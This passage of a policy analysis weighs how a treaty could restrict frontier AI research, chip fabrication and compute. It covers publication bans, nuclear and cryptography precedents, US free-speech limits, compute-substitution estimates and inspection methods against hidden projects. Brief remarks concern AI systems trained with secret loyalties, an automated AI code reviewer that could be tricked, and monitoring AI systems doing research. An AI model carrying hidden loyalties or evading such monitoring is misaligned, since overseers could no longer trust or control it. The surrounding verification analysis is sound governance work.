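The article is therefore clear about techniques that threaten inspections, but not about those that merely make AI somewhat cheaper. Officials could reduce the uncertainty by reviewing research early. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that organisations doing high-risk work register their plans in advance and submit their results before publication. He admits that what research will lead to is inherently difficult to predict.

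Anson Ho suspects that better training data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress, but "better" data may be even harder to define. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated text developers may train on, which models may generate it, or which subjects it may cover. Any of these limits would be easier to define than a ban on better data, though each would miss some improvements.

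### Banning research or only its publication

A ban on publication would slow the spread of a discovery but leave the discoverer free to use it. Suppose the ban kept every improvement inside the company that found it for two years. If algorithms improve 3x a year, everyone else would need nine times as much compute as that company for the same result. The compute they need would still fall 3x a year, but with a two-year lag. A publication ban therefore delays the moment when a small cluster becomes dangerous and gives the leading company an advantage in the meantime.

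A ban on research would slow the decline in the compute needed for a given capability. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. The table shows how long it would then take before a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today needs only 10²², the level at which MIRI's draft requires no approval. In the middle column, progress slows in proportion to effort. In the last column, it slows only with the square root of effort, as might happen if researchers now duplicate much of each other's work.

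| Research effort that remains | Years, if progress is proportional to effort | Years, if it follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 42 | 13 |
| 1% | 419 | 42 |

Even in the least favourable of these results, a ban would give governments 13 years, about three times as long as they would have without one. But the estimate assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it by the time any agreement takes effect, and the threat of prison would not deter them. He suggests keeping new models bad at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. This would also make them worse at ordinary programming, and it would not affect capable models that already exist.

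### Earlier attempts to restrict knowledge

Physicists began to censor themselves before any government asked them to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how Leo Szilard and others, fearing a German atomic bomb, began withholding papers on fission in early 1940. Probably the most important of these papers showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite an excellent material for controlling the reaction in a reactor, and the American programme used it. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and chose heavy water instead, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

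The secrecy worked partly by luck, since a German team that measured correctly would have lost very little from it. It also didn't stop the research, and the side that kept the secret built the bomb. A government that wants nobody to build superintelligence would consider that outcome a failure, even though it is a success for a country trying to win a race.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about producing nuclear weapons or fissile material "restricted data", which was secret by law from the moment anyone created it, even in a private laboratory, unless officials decided to release it. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to see some of this information so that they could develop nuclear power.

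Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist or other private group having one. Mark and Scher give the secrecy rules some credit for this, perhaps indirectly. It is hard to tell how much the rules helped, because a bomb also requires fissile material, which is very difficult to make. Chips play a similar role for AI, but more efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Secrecy about algorithms would therefore have to achieve more by itself than nuclear secrecy did.

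The courts have never settled whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

Patent secrecy orders go further than a publication ban because the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors from disclosing or even using an invention. According to Scher and colleagues, officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone. But the orders apply only when somebody files for a patent, so a company can avoid them by keeping a valuable training method as a trade secret.

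The attempt to contain cryptography is the most discouraging precedent. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption as a military item, so exporting it required a licence. Daniel Bernstein sued because the rules kept him from teaching, publishing or presenting at conferences Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written as an academic project. A district court agreed with him that software could be protected speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court was less willing to protect object code, the machine-readable version of a program. The case ended before it reached the Supreme Court and set no binding precedent.

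Strong encryption is now in every phone and web browser. Like encryption, AI algorithms are short enough to memorise or email, and many companies want them. The main difference is that encryption runs on any computer, while training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips.

All of these measures except the patent orders mainly restricted what people could say. Biologists have at least once restricted the research itself. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, they drew up voluntary guidelines on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out a short list of especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The people who would have done these experiments were themselves worried about them. A ban on research into more efficient AI algorithms would cover far more work, much of it at companies that expect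 to profit from the results.

Governments can also pay researchers to work on something else. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. This might work for AI too, since they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

### The free-speech problem in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects academic research, and Mark and Scher think it probably protects commercial AI research as well, though perhaps less strongly. If the government classified AI research as secret, courts would treat this as a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before anyone has spoken. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

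A paper on an optimiser that saves a fifth of the computation would almost certainly fail that test. The danger comes from many such papers together, none of which is an immediate threat. The government would have a better case for restricting a single breakthrough as large as the transformer, but officials would have to recognise its importance before anyone published it. The transformer was public for years before most people understood what it would lead to.

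Restrictions on models are easier to defend. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights (its parameters), because they are instructions to a machine and people don't use them to exchange ideas. Even if it did, they think courts would probably uphold a licensing system for training and releasing models, because its procedures would give developers enough legal safeguards. This suggests that the United States could more easily ban experiments above a certain size than papers about them. Article VIII requires both bans, and signing a treaty would not get around the First Amendment, because American courts put the Constitution above treaties.

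US rulemaking is also slow. Congress would first have to pass a law clearly authorizing an agency to restrict research. Each major new rule could then spend 90 days in White House review, up to 60 days open for public comment, and 90 days in a final review. During those eight months, algorithms improving 3x a year would halve the compute needed for a given capability. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, and rules about military or foreign affairs can already skip the comment period. Without such exemptions, the United States could not keep up with a treaty body that can move the boundary in a day.

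Mark and Scher support restricting dangerous AI, so they have no reason to exaggerate these obstacles. They still conclude that a scheme for classifying research might depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI is an immediate threat.

### What AI companies already keep secret

AI companies keep much of their research secret without any law requiring it, mainly to stay ahead of competitors. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models independently, describes this secrecy first-hand on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a 2026 report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question had to be obviously connected to that risk, so METR couldn't just ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For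 months, only a few people at METR could discuss the material. For three weeks, one employee who tested a company's defences from inside couldn't tell his manager how the work was going.

Developers still make plenty of their knowledge public. By mid-2025 they had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and had openly released the weights of many. Two of the 2025 releases, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each took four to five times that much compute to train. An open model doesn't reveal everything about how its developer trained it, but others can modify it or train smaller models on its output. DeepSeek also published a description of the system it uses to run its models efficiently. In 2026 the AI company Hugging Face published the code of an agent that researches and writes machine-learning software by itself.

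Scher estimates that if the leading companies stopped all leaks, outsiders would be limited to open research perhaps several months behind the frontier. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a six-month lag means outsiders need about 1.7 times as much compute for the same result. He also doubts that companies could keep their secrets from a determined government, because an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge that an engineer can remember and take elsewhere.

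### Four ways to handle new discoveries

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, compares four policies on who should see AI research:

- Under total research transparency, nearly all algorithms, code and experiments at the frontier would be public. Anyone could buy time in the research data centres and run experiments there. The models' weights and some of the training data would stay secret.
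- Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside secure sites with American and Chinese auditors. Only approved reports, finished models and the researchers themselves could leave.
- Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could not send information out. Finished models could still leave.
- Under the last policy, governments would ban AI research that uses a lot of compute, much as MIRI proposes.

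The planners guess what share of algorithmic progress would reach hidden projects under each policy. They call these guesses very rough and note that they themselves are not security experts. The last column of the table converts each share into a hidden project's yearly gain, assuming research improves algorithms 3x a year. For example, a hidden project that receives 67% of each year's progress gains 3^0.67, or about 2.1x, a year.

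| Policy | Share that leaks | What a hidden project gains in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | about 40x |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | about 13x |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | about 2x |
| Ban on compute-intensive research | Nothing new to leak | Only what it discovers itself |

A third of progress does not leak even under total transparency because some improvements, such as huge collections of training data, are hard to copy. Filtered transparency stops less than a third of the leaks that total transparency would allow, mainly because researchers can talk about their work after they go home. To stop many more leaks, governments would have to confine the researchers. Plan A would also slow algorithmic progress, so the real gains would be smaller than those in the table. The ban would also miss some research, since researchers can test many ideas on a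 few chips.

The planners recommend total transparency. They worry more about governments regulating AI badly than about hidden projects. If research is secret, the only experts who understand the latest systems work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. If it is public, academics and rival companies can look for flaws in a developer's argument that its model is safe. They could also look for secret loyalties that a company or government had trained into a model. Planned Obsolescence adds that rules could be simpler, because outsiders could see when a company was violating the spirit of a vague principle and say so immediately.

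Companies would also have less reason to look for better algorithms if their competitors could copy them the same day, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Some people do research for prestige or out of curiosity, and a company that invents a method still gets to use it first. Google published the transformer for anyone to use, and many other advances came from researchers who gave their work away.

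Total transparency would be very hard to achieve politically. The METR author, who likes the idea, writes that it would force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited system based on independent auditors.

Keeping the weights secret while publishing everything else would be difficult too. The planners would cap the data leaving a research site at about one megabyte per second. A model with 100 billion one-byte parameters could still get out in about 28 hours, so the cap would work only if somebody noticed the transfer. They would also post all outgoing data online so that anyone could read the research, which might help outsiders spot a theft.

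Plan A and Article VIII of MIRI's draft both aim to stop companies from developing new algorithms, which is Plan A's main protection against leaks. They differ most over discoveries that somebody makes anyway. Under MIRI's draft, a researcher who stumbled on a much better training method would report it to a secure facility, which would try to contain it. Under Plan A's total transparency, hidden projects could read about it as soon as everyone else. The benefits of openness may well outweigh that risk for an optimiser that saves a fifth of the computation. But publishing a discovery as important as the transformer would irreversibly give every hidden project about two years of progress at once.

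## How much algorithmic progress depends on compute

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a hardware freeze might slow algorithmic progress too. If it slowed progress enough, governments could avoid the legal trouble of restricting research. Most of the estimates so far assume that algorithms keep improving 3x a year whatever happens to hardware, which probably makes a hardware freeze look less effective than it is.

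### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied how much compute it takes to develop algorithmic innovations. He catalogued 36 that were used in pre-training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They include the transformer, methods of splitting text into tokens, and ways of spreading training across many chips. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have stayed within various compute caps.

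The table gives counts from his list, treating an H100 as 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirteen papers didn't give enough detail to estimate the hardware.

| Cap | Innovations that fit under it |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP in total | 18 of 36 |
| 10²² FLOP in total | 24 of 36 |
| 10²³ FLOP in total | 29 of 36 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in total | 36 of 36 |
| 8 H100s | 14 of 23 |
| 16 H100s | 16 of 23 |

Barnett concludes that about half of the innovations needed less computing power than 8 H100s provide, and that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. MIRI's draft treaty would leave 16 H100s unmonitored and allow training runs below 10²² FLOP without approval, so researchers could have developed most of these innovations within its compute limits. Training the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine whose eight GPUs together had less than a tenth of the computing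 power of one H100.

Nine of the innovations took almost no operations to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to test them. However, some needed many chips for a short time. One method of dividing a model among GPUs needed hardware equivalent to almost 480 H100s. A cap on hardware would have blocked that work, but a cap on total operations would not have.

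The method misses a lot of compute. Papers rarely describe failed experiments, and Barnett could not count work inside closed companies or later tests of whether an idea still worked at larger scale. The hardware figures probably also overstate how much small clusters can do, since nine of the thirteen innovations with no hardware figure used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. On the other hand, researchers under a cap could economise or wait longer. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, which is more than the total used for each of 29 of the 36 innovations.

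Algorithmic innovations are also using more compute. Among those that used a significant amount, the number of operations grew 2.5x a year and the amount of hardware grew 2.1x. If this continues to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow progress. But researchers tend to use whatever chips they have, so the trend doesn't prove that new ideas need this much compute.

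### Innovations that work better at larger scale

Barnett's count treats every innovation as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much compute each innovation saves and whether the saving depends on the size of the training run.

Researchers began with a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. The combined reduction was 7.9x, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, the previous leading design for language models. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap.

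Next, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

error above the unavoidable minimum = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer, as a multiple of the transformer's own, therefore grows with C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or about 2.4x for every tenfold increase in compute. Undoing the improvements made to transformers since 2017 hardly changed the exponent.

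These curves, extended to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and combined with estimates from other papers, imply a total compute saving of 3,360x since 2012. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data account for 88% of that saving on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as training compute grows. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving may be only 20x, less than the 32x that Gundlach and colleagues expect from ten years of Moore's law.

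This suggests that small users gain less from algorithmic progress, but a hidden project need not be small enough for that to help a regulator. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds, and the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft would perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 24 days. A hidden cluster of that size would have received the full 3,360x gain, and would miss out only on future innovations that pay off at much larger scales.

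Large-scale compute also helps researchers find innovations. An idea whose benefit grows with compute may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without a large cluster might drop it. Scher adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. Inventing the transformer took very little compute, but developers needed far more to discover how valuable it was.

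*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses an earlier version of these results to draw out policy implications. It reports that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 13 months for training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every 7 months along the path compute actually took. At the slower rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take about seven years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, instead of a little under four. A cap on training would then work for longer without restrictions on research, and the case for those restrictions would be weaker. The same reasoning counts against Plan A, which lets training runs grow while holding back algorithms, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements more valuable and easier to notice.

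These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation from very small models. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total saving could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The experiments also left out improvements in training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares old and new models and datasets and finds that, on what it calls a naive interpretation, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from the data. Forethought mentions evidence that filtering data helps less as compute grows. If so, small projects would benefit most from this kind of progress, and a hardware freeze would do little to stop it.

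### Can more researchers replace chips?

If a freeze kept chips scarce, companies could hire more researchers to choose experiments more carefully. To study how well this would work, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are.

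Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the best current model, and those became more expensive as models grew. Allowing for this gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

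We can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for experiments as for training. A later paper by Whitfill and others assumes that training takes a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, which would mean that experiments use nine times as much as training. The size of the ratio matters less than whether it stayed constant, which nobody outside the companies knows.

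Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. The table shows how the pace of research would compare with today's at different values of σ. It weights labour and compute equally, as Davidson does.

| Source of the estimate | σ | A tenth of the compute, same labour | 1,000 times the labour, same compute | Unlimited labour, same compute |
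|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, all compute | 2.58 | 46% | 330x | No limit |
| Top of Davidson's range | 1 | 32% | 32x | No limit |
| Bottom of Davidson's range | 0.83 | 28% | 10x | 32x |
| American manufacturing | 0.7 | 24% | 5x | 6x |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | About 0 | 10% | 1x | 1x |

If the stock of chips would otherwise grow tenfold every two years, a production moratorium would leave researchers with a tenth of the compute they would have had after two years. By every estimate, that would more than halve the pace of research unless companies added labour. The estimates differ on how much of the slowdown added labour could offset.

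Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than manufacturing. Researchers can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and design better ones, and each improvement in algorithms lets the same chips run more experiments. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

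This is a good argument against a σ near zero, but Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken it. If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer at larger scales, progress could have looked steady even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas.

### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

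time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so E must keep growing for algorithms to keep improving at a constant rate. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve the growth rate of time horizons.

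Whitfill and colleagues base future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, which they call primarily illustrative, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

The model assumes that labour never limits research, so it cannot show any acceleration from AI researchers. When human staff are added to the model, halving compute growth still slows growth in the time horizon by about 45%. The model also assumes that the relation between compute and time horizon will continue to follow a power law. In tests on different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, the power law held fairly well, with some levelling off among the largest. Allowing for the levelling off makes the delays longer.

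A production moratorium would be more drastic than this scenario, because experimental compute would stop growing altogether. With E constant, the gain in algorithmic efficiency after *t* years is

(1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where *g* is the growth rate at the start, about 1.1 for algorithms that improve 3x a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ ÷ β at 0.95, so β is about 1.05 if λ is 1. The table applies this to the $500,000 cluster of 16 H100s, with hardware prices constant. Its last row uses the version of the model with human staff.

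| During a five-year moratorium | Gain from algorithms | Hardware cost of the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving 3x a year | 243x | about $2,100 |
| Research depends on compute alone | about 6x | about $81,000 |
| Research also depends on staff, who grow 1.6x a year | about 13x | about $38,000 |

If the model is right, a moratorium would have much of the same effect as a research freeze. A research freeze on its own would leave the cost at about $68,000 while hardware kept improving. But the result is sensitive to λ. If λ were 0.5, the gain in the middle row would also be about 13x.

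A node freeze or a performance cap would slow algorithmic progress much less, because companies could keep buying more chips. If price-performance stopped improving but spending kept growing 3.5x a year, the model implies that algorithms would still improve about 2.3x a year.

### DeepSeek and the effect of scarcity

These calculations assume that researchers facing a compute shortage would keep working on the same kinds of problems. Barnett suggests that scarcity might instead push them towards innovations that take less compute to develop and are more useful for small models. A hardware freeze could then encourage the kind of research that makes hidden clusters dangerous.

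The usual example is DeepSeek, which became known for efficient models while American export controls limited the chips it could buy. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. Those five include a way of compressing what a model has to store about earlier text and a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token. One would expect methods like these from a company short of chips.

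DeepSeek's five entries in Barnett's catalogue, however, are poor evidence that a company can innovate with very few chips. Three of them each took more than 10²³ FLOP to develop, at least about a hundred times the catalogue's median. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals, but far more than a project limited to 16 H100s would have. Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so the catalogue probably overstates DeepSeek's share.

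It is also hard to know what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. Any company that pays for compute benefits from using less of it, and Google's researchers, who had plenty, published their own method of reducing the memory a model needs for earlier text. Scarcity probably affects which problems researchers choose, but we can't tell how much from DeepSeek alone.

### When AI systems do the research

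A thousandfold increase in research labour would be absurd if companies had to hire people. It is much less absurd if AI systems do the work, because a company can run many copies. Whitfill and Wu give the number of copies as

copies = algorithmic efficiency × inference compute ÷ compute per copy

With a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms would let a company run more AIs as researchers, which could find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu find that when σ is below 1, this loop accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone would also produce runaway progress. They consider that fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the loop can accelerate without limit under much weaker conditions.

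There is little public evidence of how far AI research has been automated. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%, which is useful but very small compared with a year's normal progress. Scher writes that by mid-2026 the leading companies were working to automate their own researchers' jobs, but humans were still important in the process. Scher also writes that nobody has publicly established how much compute limits research at the frontier.

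AI systems that do research also need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, inference and training as separate points at which compute could run short. A moratorium would make a company choose between using its chips to run more of these AI researchers and using them to run more experiments.

Suppose that AI increased research labour a thousandfold while a moratorium left researchers with a tenth of the compute they would have had. Research would still go about 1.5 times as fast as it does now if σ is 0.83, but only about half as fast if σ is 0.7, the manufacturing estimate. Nobody can currently measure σ well enough to tell which case is right.

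Forecasts of the outcome are therefore mostly informed guesses. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Davidson separately gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. A gain that large would cut the cost of the $500,000 cluster's capability to $5, and freezing hardware would hardly matter.

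A hardware freeze is therefore most likely to slow algorithmic progress if it begins before AI can do most AI research. After that, governments would also have to control how existing chips are used, for instance by barring AI systems from researching better algorithms. Scher thinks intensive monitoring of AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they can run on consumer hardware.

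## Checking a freeze on factories and a freeze on ideas

Inspectors could check a freeze on chipmaking much more easily than a freeze on research. A leading fab can cost $20 billion and depends on 180-tonne machines from a single company, while a better training algorithm may be short enough to send in an email. The difficulty of checking fabs also depends on what a treaty forbids. It is fairly easy to confirm that a fab is shut, harder to confirm that a working fab makes only permitted chips, and hardest to confirm that nobody is developing the next process node.

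### Confirming that a fab is shut

Barnett and colleagues give the technology for confirming a shutdown their highest readiness grade. They suggest using satellite images and electricity monitoring.

Fabs run day and night, so production would also affect water use, deliveries of chemicals and the number of people arriving for each shift. An owner who hoped to restart might keep the air filters running and the machines on standby. Electricity use would then fall but not to zero, so inspectors would probably want to go inside and seal the machines.

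A government could instead build a fab in secret. Inspectors could list nearly every EUV machine in the world, because ASML made almost all of them and ships only a few dozen a year. ASML's engineers also service the machines, so they would have a good chance of noticing if one went missing. The older DUV machines are harder to track, because dealers sell them second-hand and China has begun to make its own.

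Even a small hidden production line could add a lot of computing power. Suppose it finished 1,000 wafers a month, compared with tens of thousands at a large commercial fab. With about 60 large dies on each wafer and a 40% yield like SMIC's, it would produce 24,000 working dies a month. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies and is about three-quarters as fast as an H100, so a year's output would equal more than 100,000 H100s, if the government could also get enough high-bandwidth memory.

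### Confirming that a fab makes only permitted chips

Satellites and electricity meters are enough to verify a freeze only if the whole fab closes. Yudkowsky and Soares would let fabs keep making phone chips, but such a fab looks the same from above as one making AI chips. Performance caps and quotas have the same problem.

Inspectors could check a chip before, during or after manufacture. Scher points out that chip designers use software from a few companies, such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and need a design kit that each fab supplies for its own process. Before manufacture, these suppliers could turn away anyone without approval. During manufacture, inspectors could compare the masks with approved designs. Afterwards, independent laboratories could take chips apart to work out how powerful they are.

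Taking chips apart works well against a company that sells its products, because inspectors can simply buy them. It would miss a batch that a government kept for itself. To catch that batch, inspectors would have to pick wafers at random from the production line. If a share *f* of the wafers is illegal and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one wafer in a thousand is illegal, inspectors have to examine about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. At a fab that finishes 30,000 wafers a month, that share is 30 wafers a month. With an 80% yield, those would provide about 17,000 large dies a year, more than half the number of H100s needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

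Checking masks is more efficient, since even a single illegal wafer needs its own masks. But inspectors would have to check every mask that enters a machine, which means staying in the fab permanently.

TSMC's record suggests that inspectors should focus more on chip designs than on customers. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, TSMC has produced more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of US rules. Huawei obtained dies through another company, so TSMC could see what it was making but not who would end up with it. Unlike a rule about who may receive chips, a ban on certain designs would avoid this problem, because the masks are the same whoever places the order.

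### Confirming that nobody is developing the next node

Fabs can develop new processes on the machines they already have, so this research may be invisible from outside. It also resembles legal work, since engineers raising a process's yield do many of the same things as engineers trying to make it denser. Inspectors could measure test wafers for finer features, but only if they knew which wafers to ask for. The list of measures by Barnett and colleagues has no separate entry for this task.

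China completed its EUV prototype months before Reuters reported on it, so a project like this can get that far without the public knowing. Intelligence agencies may have known more.

Inspectors who missed the research behind a new node would have another chance to detect it later, because a node has little effect until a fab uses it to make chips in volume, and those chips would have visibly denser circuits. A node freeze could therefore hold even if some research went undetected, though a country that had already done the research could start mass production sooner after breaking the treaty.

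### Who might break a research ban

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and its own hidden data centres. Established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek have the most expertise, but they generally obey the law and inspectors know where they are. Rogue academics and other small groups might continue their research out of conviction, but they would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach to AI.

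He lists 28 measures against them, in four groups:

| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Organisations that declare themselves to inspectors | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, signed statements from staff |
| Chips in monitored data centres | 5 | Review of training code and data, scanning what people ask AI models to do |
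| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Protecting algorithms, keeping models bad at AI research |

Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, do not verify anything by themselves. Scher includes them because they would give other countries more confidence.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects as a result, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret government project would not produce a fine to share, so the treaty's members would need to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

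Whistleblowing works best against large projects. Suppose each participant has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project each year, independently of the others. A project with 200 people then has a 63% chance of exposure each year, while one with 20 people has less than a 10% chance. If AI systems did most of the research, a dangerous project might need only a few people.

**Resident auditors** would work full-time inside companies likely to do forbidden research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company would have a harder job, because a forbidden experiment can look much like permitted work on the same computers.

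**Automated code review** could help check a freeze on algorithmic progress. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. Companies already use similar tools to look for bugs. It would be hard to prove that the system was given all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

**Interviews** have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. The convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host may not refuse. No country has used this power. Perhaps the threat of an inspection is enough to deter violations, but a research ban that relied on surprise inspections would need governments to do something they have so far been unwilling to do.

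Scher also sees particular value in reviewing training runs for unfamiliar methods. A group that had discovered a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster would probably want to use it on a large one. If inspectors monitored nearly all the large clusters, they could catch the group then. This would not stop a government with a large hidden data centre.

### How many people inspectors would have to watch

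Scher and colleagues estimate that between thousands and tens of millions of people could contribute to forbidden AI research. The low figure covers technical staff at the leading AI companies, while the high one includes all software engineers and everyone who works for an AI chip company. They consider tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. Interviewing 30,000 people for two hours each per year would take about 35 full-time interviewers and cost little, but interviewing tens of millions would be impractical.

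He speculatively guesses that a ban would leave 1% to 10% of the research effort, which would be equivalent to 300 to 3,000 of those 30,000 researchers. The threat of prison would mainly deter people at companies that obey the law, and would hardly deter people whose own government had ordered the research. Much of the remaining effort might therefore go into secret state projects, which are the most dangerous kind.

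### Why nobody can find a few chips

About half of the algorithmic innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than 8 H100s. Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable, because he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. At 2025 prices, 8 H100s cost about $250,000. They fit in a single server and draw less than 6 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Even if inspectors found the server, many owners would have a legal use for it.

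Investigators can sometimes trace small purchases. The American research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers included the chips in much larger contracts and bought them through uncredentialed companies. C4ADS traced such chips using Chinese government records and corporate data. A secret project would presumably avoid leaving such records, so we can infer little from this case about how many purchases investigators miss.

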